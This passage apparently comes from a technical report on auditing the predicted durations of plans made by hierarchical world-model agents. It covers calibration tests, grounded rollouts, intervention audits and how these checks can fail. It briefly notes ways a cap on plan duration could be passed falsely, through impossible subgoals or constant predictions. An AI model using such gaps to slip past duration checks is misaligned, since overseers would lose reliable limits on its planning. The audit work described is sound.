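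Unfamiliar subgoals are a problem for either kind of head. In one simulated world from the 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues, an agent has to find a sword and a shield before it fights a monster, and it can't put either down again. About 3% of the subgoals its generator proposed were states that can't exist, and about 5% were states it could no longer reach, such as being without the sword after picking it up. A head trained only on subgoals that the agent went on to reach has no examples of unreachable ones, so it may predict an ordinary duration for an impossible jump.

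To remedy this, they took half of the training subgoals from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task, and a quarter from the generator itself. When a subgoal is impossible, the agent never reaches it and every update adds a step, so the estimate climbs towards the last bin. Training on this mix reduced the errors for both kinds of impossible subgoal, and the agent did better in new levels.

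Recordings that end too early cause a similar bias. A jump still in progress when the recording stops has no known duration. If the training program drops these jumps, the head learns mostly from short ones. In the simulated house, episodes stopped after 20 steps, and Eysenbach and colleagues made sure training didn't treat running out of time as reaching the goal.

Selection can make even an unbiased head misleading. Suppose a planner compares 300 plans that all take 1,000 steps, and the head's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 100 steps. The lowest of the 300 predictions will be around 710. A planner that prefers quick plans will pick that plan, and a cap of 800 steps won't reject it. Even without that preference, the cap selects for underestimates, because a plan that takes too long gets through only if its predicted duration is too low.

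Eysenbach and colleagues call the equivalent errors in their maps "wormholes". If the network wrongly predicts that two distant places are close together, the search plans a route directly between them. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks reduced the problem and raised success by 10–20% for goals at least ten steps away. An auditor could also keep a second head that the planner never uses, ideally trained on different recordings so that it doesn't make the same mistakes.

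### A calibration test

To find out whether the predictions are good enough for a cap, an auditor could compare them with what happens:

1. Let the planner make 200 plans for tasks that were not in the training data.
2. Record the predicted 95% quantile of each plan's total duration.
3. Carry out the plans and count the primitive steps. Any plan still unfinished when it passes its predicted quantile counts as an overrun.

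About 10 of the 200 plans should overrun. If the predictions are correct and the runs are independent, the chance of 20 or more overruns is below 1%.

The auditor should also count overruns separately for short and long plans and for familiar and unfamiliar subgoals, since good results in one group can mask errors in another. Zhao and colleagues similarly reported errors by distance in a simulated world where they could calculate the true durations. Comparing the planner's chosen plans with randomly drawn ones would show how much selection matters.

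The auditor should check that the head's quantile loss on new plans is clearly lower than that of the best constant prediction, because a head could pass a calibration test by giving every plan the same large number. A ranking test would also miss errors of scale. Eysenbach and colleagues used a measure that depends only on the order of the predicted distances, so a head that halved every duration would get the same score.

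The auditor would have to repeat the test whenever the developer retrains the policy that carries out the jumps, because the same jump may then take longer.

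## Checking a plan's duration by running it

An auditor who doubts a plan's predicted duration can carry out the plan one primitive step at a time and count the steps. We call this a *grounded rollout*. The auditor can run it in a simulator or a fine-grained world model, or can look for the plan's subgoals in recordings of real execution. These three methods measure slightly different things.

### Simulators, fine-grained models and logs

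In a simulator, the auditor puts the robot in the plan's starting state and lets the agent's own lower-level controller try to steer it to each subgoal in turn. The office robot might take 90 primitive steps to leave the office and 350 to reach the stairs, where the plan assumed 80 and 320. The step count measures how long this controller needs under the simulator's physics.

Jumps of random length have no single correct duration, so the auditor has to compare the distribution of states the model predicts with the distribution the policy actually reaches. Farebrother and colleagues ran their policies 64 times for each of 256 pairs of starting state and goal, picked 2,048 of the visited states at geometrically distributed times, and compared them with 2,048 samples from the model. If the model's samples lie closer to the start than the real ones, its jumps are shorter than the discount factor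 implies. Because this comparison tests the model as a whole, it can't verify the duration of any single jump.

Without a simulator, the auditor can use a fine-grained model to fill in the steps between subgoals. A planner uses this model to search for actions that lead to the first subgoal, and the auditor counts the predicted steps until the predicted state is close enough to that subgoal. This shows whether the developer's coarse and fine models are consistent, but not whether either is accurate.

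Zhang and colleagues did something similar with expert recordings. Their fine model predicted from one subgoal to the next, then restarted from an encoding of the real frame. An auditor checking a plan has no real frames for the later subgoals. HWM's fine model could start each stretch from the predicted subgoal, because it shares a latent space with the coarse model. H-JEPA's fine model can't do this, so the auditor would have to continue from its last prediction, and errors would build up.

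With logs, the auditor finds when the robot reached each subgoal and subtracts the timestamps. Zhang and colleagues located events this way in 16 DROID clips of people using a robot arm to pick up objects and put them down. They took the grasp to be the first frame in which the gripper's closure exceeded 85% of its maximum. Each clip is 108 frames long, which is 7.2 seconds at the true frame rate but would be 1.8 seconds at the frame rate incorrectly labeled in the files.

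Logs include delays that a simulator may leave out, such as people standing in the way or a planner that takes 16 seconds to choose an action. But they cover only what somebody has already done. The DROID logs record how fast the human operators worked, and a planner could be much slower.

### Running the plan and counting

For a simulator, the procedure could look like this:

1. Save the whole plan before running anything, including every subgoal and any predicted durations.
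2. Decide how close the robot has to get for a subgoal to count as reached, and set a limit on the number of primitive steps for each subgoal.
3. Put the simulator in the plan's starting state and run the controller towards the first subgoal, counting primitive steps.
4. Move on to the next subgoal by whatever rule the agent itself uses, without resetting the robot.
5. Add up the counts, then repeat from step 3 with different random seeds.

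The settings in Zhang and colleagues' AntMaze tests are a reasonable guide for step 2. The robot had to get within 1.0 units of the goal in at most 350 primitive steps, on routes that took an expert 82 steps on average.

The number of runs needed depends on how sure the auditor wants to be. If 59 independent runs all stay within a time limit, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than one run in twenty would exceed it, because $0.95^{59} \approx 0.049$.

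The rule in step 4 matters most for plans that include waiting. Suppose the robot is meant to wait outside the loading bay for an hour. If the agent moves on as soon as its state matches the subgoal, the wait takes zero steps, since the robot is already there. That count is correct, because the agent wouldn't wait in reality either. But if the agent runs an option that ends when the door opens, or switches subgoals on a schedule, the auditor has to do the same, and the count will then include the hour.

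### When the robot never reaches a subgoal

Suppose the first three jumps take 90, 350 and 210 steps, but on the fourth the robot fails to cross the lobby within the 2,000-step limit. The auditor should record the fourth jump as "more than 2,000 steps". The run has taken at least 2,650 steps, or about 11 minutes, although the plan was supposed to take five.

Leaving out runs that hit the step limit would make plans look shorter than they are. If 150 out of 200 runs finish in 1,000 steps on average and the other 50 are stopped at a limit of 4,000, the average for all 200 is at least 1,750.

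The auditor then has to find the cause. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* distinguishes coarse plans that don't lead to the goal from valid plans whose subgoals the fine planner can't reach. One test is to replace the failed subgoal with a real recorded state from about the same point on the route. If the controller reaches that state, the original subgoal was probably the problem. If it doesn't, the controller may be too weak, as it sometimes was when Caselli and colleagues tried this.

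If a plan includes an impossible subgoal, such as a robot halfway through a wall, nobody can run the plan to measure its duration. A rule that limits duration would have to reject such plans, or a developer could use them to pass the audit.

### An audit of imagined effects

The closest existing audit tests whether a world model predicts the right consequences of actions. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, starts by fixing the quantity of interest, the number of environment steps to look ahead, and the range of situations and actions to test. Fixing these before seeing any model's results prevents an auditor from choosing a distance at which the model happens to do well. The audit then has three gates:

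- **Capture:** can a probe read the quantity from the model's encodings of real observations?
- **Resolvability:** when different actions lead to different real outcomes, can the probe detect the difference in encodings of those outcomes?
- **Propagation:** when the model imagines the same actions, does the probe find the same difference in the imagined outcomes?

If a model fails either of the first two gates, Vakalis calls its propagation "uncertified". The model has neither passed nor failed the third gate, because the probe was not good enough to judge it. This happened to all three versions of TD-MPC2 in one part of the study.

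The main test used a simulated running cheetah and three separately trained versions of LeWorldModel. The quantity of interest was the speed of the cheetah's torso five environment steps later. Each model was tested in 96 sets of situations, with three starting states and six comparisons between actions in each set. The table shows the $R^2$ of the probe's readings against the true values. A negative value in the last column means the readings were less accurate than predicting that the actions make no difference.

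| Task and model | Current quantity | Effect, read from real outcomes | Effect, read from imagined outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel (3 versions) | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA (5 versions) | Passed | About 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Spinning an object with a finger, LeWorldModel (3 versions) | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

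On the cheetah, the probe could read the current speed from LeWorldModel's states, but the imagined effects were much worse than no prediction at all. The probe was also fairly poor at reading the effects from real outcomes, but this doesn't explain the result, because it did reliably better on real outcomes than on imagined ones.

The model's latent states changed in roughly the right direction overall, but the part of the change that encodes speed was nearly perpendicular to the true effect and about twice as large. A general measure of distance between latent states would therefore not have revealed the error.

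The failure was less severe elsewhere. PreJEPA, which predicts on top of a frozen image encoder, mostly underestimated the effects. Only one of the three LeWorldModel versions did worse than predicting no effect on the finger task. But in all 11 cases, the imagined outcomes were worse than the real ones. Vakalis doesn't claim that these errors make planning fail, and the tests looked only five environment steps ahead.

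Fixing the number of steps in advance is difficult with a jumpy model because the auditor has to know which real moment an imagined outcome represents before comparing it with a real one. With HWM, the auditor could take 20 recorded actions, encode them as a macro-action, and compare the prediction with the real state 20 steps later. But when the planner's search produces a macro-action that no recording contains, the auditor doesn't know how many steps it covers, and the audit can't determine that number.

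The gates would still help in checking durations. An auditor who wants to read elapsed time from latent states should first check that a probe can tell a real five-minute trip from a real 65-minute one. If the corridor looks the same after both trips, the probe fails at the second gate, and the auditor should report the duration as uncertified.

### Testing the response to a known change

Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, propose auditing world models the way engineers test other dynamic systems, by making a small known change to the input and measuring the response. They run a sequence of actions in a simulator, reset it exactly, change only the first action and run the sequence again. If $\Delta$ is the true difference between the two outcomes and $\hat\Delta$ is the difference the model predicts, the score is

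$$\frac{\|\hat\Delta-\Delta\|}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

A perfect model scores 0, a model that ignores the change scores 1, and anything above 1 is worse than ignoring it. The final score is an average that gives more weight to larger true responses.

They kept most of a TD-MPC2 model fixed and retrained its predictor on 100,000 interactions from one of three sources: expert demonstrations, demonstrations with random noise added to the actions, or a uniform sweep of the workspace. The table shows the scores for 34,400 changed actions in a task where a robot arm inserts a peg. The last column replaces the predictions with encodings of the real outcomes, which shows how much of the error comes from the probe.

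| Steps predicted | Demonstrations | Noisy demonstrations | Sweep | Real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 1.53 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 1.43 | 1.98 | 0.20 |

After ten steps, all three models did worse than if they had ignored the change. In an easier task, pushing a cube, the model trained on demonstrations scored 0.97 at ten steps, and the other two scored above 1.

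At five steps, the first two models had fairly similar errors in predicting the state itself (0.154 and 0.120), but one scored almost twice as high as the other when an action changed. An ordinary error measure would not have revealed this large difference. Noise in the training actions presumably helped because the model could learn what happens when the expert does something slightly different.

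Gaggar and colleagues point out that the test currently works only in simulation, because nobody can reset the real world exactly. This is less of a problem for durations, because an auditor can know the right answer without a second run. The auditor could take a recorded sequence of actions, insert 20 steps of standing still while nothing else in the scene moves, and encode both versions as macro-actions. The predicted duration should rise by 20 steps. The longer sequence should stay within the range of lengths used in training.

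This test would detect a duration head that leaves out waiting time, but not one whose predictions are always 50 steps too low, because a constant error cancels out when the auditor subtracts one prediction from the other. The auditor still needs some real step counts to find that error.

### Problems with fine-grained models as judges

If a fine-grained model fills the gaps, errors build up again, which jumps were meant to avoid. HWM's fine model was less accurate than its coarse one beyond about a second and a half, so it is good for checking short jumps but poor for the long ones, which an auditor most needs to check. If each fine prediction covers five primitive steps, the five-minute trip to the loading bay takes a chain of 240 predictions.

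Errors in the predicted effects of actions are especially harmful here. The fine planner searches for actions that reach the subgoal, so if the model overestimates how far an action moves the robot, the count will be too low.

Comparing several separately trained fine models could reveal errors, but their agreement may be misleading. Vakalis compared the disagreement among the five versions of PreJEPA with their actual error. The rank correlation between the two was 0.68 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.03 when the actions were random. The models can therefore agree on a wrong count for an unusual plan.

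### Problems with simulators and controllers

Many real tasks have no simulator. Zhang and colleagues scored their DROID plans against recordings because they had no usable simulator of those scenes. Even a good simulator can give the wrong duration if it starts in the wrong state. In Zhang and colleagues' four-room world, each door has a 50% chance of being closed at the start of an episode, so the same start and goal can require different routes in different episodes. A simulator of the office would also have to model how long people take to unlock a door.

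The count also depends on the controller. Caselli and colleagues gave their hierarchical planner 50 primitive steps to reach Push-T goals 25 steps away. They varied how far ahead the fine planner looked and kept the world models and the coarse planner the same.

| Fine planner's horizon | Predicted steps executed before replanning | Success within 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 89% |
| 3 | 1 | 71% |
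| 5 | 1 | 44% |
| 5 | 5 | 79% |

An auditor would have found that 11% of runs take more than 50 steps with one controller setting and 56% with another. A measured duration therefore applies only to the controller that produced it, and the auditor has to record the controller's settings along with the step count. A developer who later installs a faster controller shortens the time every existing plan takes, without changing the coarse model.

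### Plans that the agent abandons

An agent that replans often may never reach the subgoals that the auditor wants to time. H-JEPA's four-level agent replans four times in the 40 primitive steps that its first top-level prediction covers, so its logs may include none of the states in its original plan.

In a simulator, the auditor can run the same task in two ways. In a *frozen run*, the controller follows the original plan to its last subgoal. This measures how far ahead the plan reached when the agent chose its first action, which is the quantity that a cap on the plan's time span limits. In a *live run*, the agent replans as usual, which measures how long it takes to finish the task.

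Frozen runs work less well for long plans, as Caselli and colleagues found, because the agent can't correct bad subgoals along the way. An auditor should therefore expect more unfinished runs from long plans, which give a minimum duration instead of an exact one.

### Comparing the count with a duration head and a decoder

A duration head, a decoder and a grounded rollout have different weaknesses, so an auditor can use each to check the others. A disagreement between them can help the auditor find the cause.

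| What the auditor finds | Likely cause | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Every count is about four times the head's prediction | Wrong frame rate in the training data | Time a known event in the recordings |
| One count is far too high and the others match | Unreachable subgoal or stuck controller | Replace the subgoal with a real recorded state |
| The head's prediction is far above the count | A wait that leaves the view unchanged, or an error in the head | Insert known waits and see whether the prediction rises correctly |
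| The count matches, but the robot ends up somewhere the decoded picture doesn't show | Loose definition of reaching a subgoal, or an error in the decoder | Encode and decode the robot's real final view |

Caselli and colleagues used a decoder and runs of the controller to find out why their planner failed. When the coarse model predicted states from recorded actions, the decoded pictures were almost as good as those decoded from real states, with a structural similarity of 0.983 compared with 0.991. But the subgoals chosen by the planner's search decoded to smeared pictures, and the controller had trouble reaching them. Since the decoder worked well on other predictions, the smearing suggested that the subgoals were bad.

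Even if the three methods agree, they may share a source of error. A head trained on runs from the same simulator will match the simulator's counts even if both are wrong about the real robot. Timing a few runs of the real robot with a stopwatch would reveal an error that all three share, even if the robot replans so often that the auditor can time only the whole trip.
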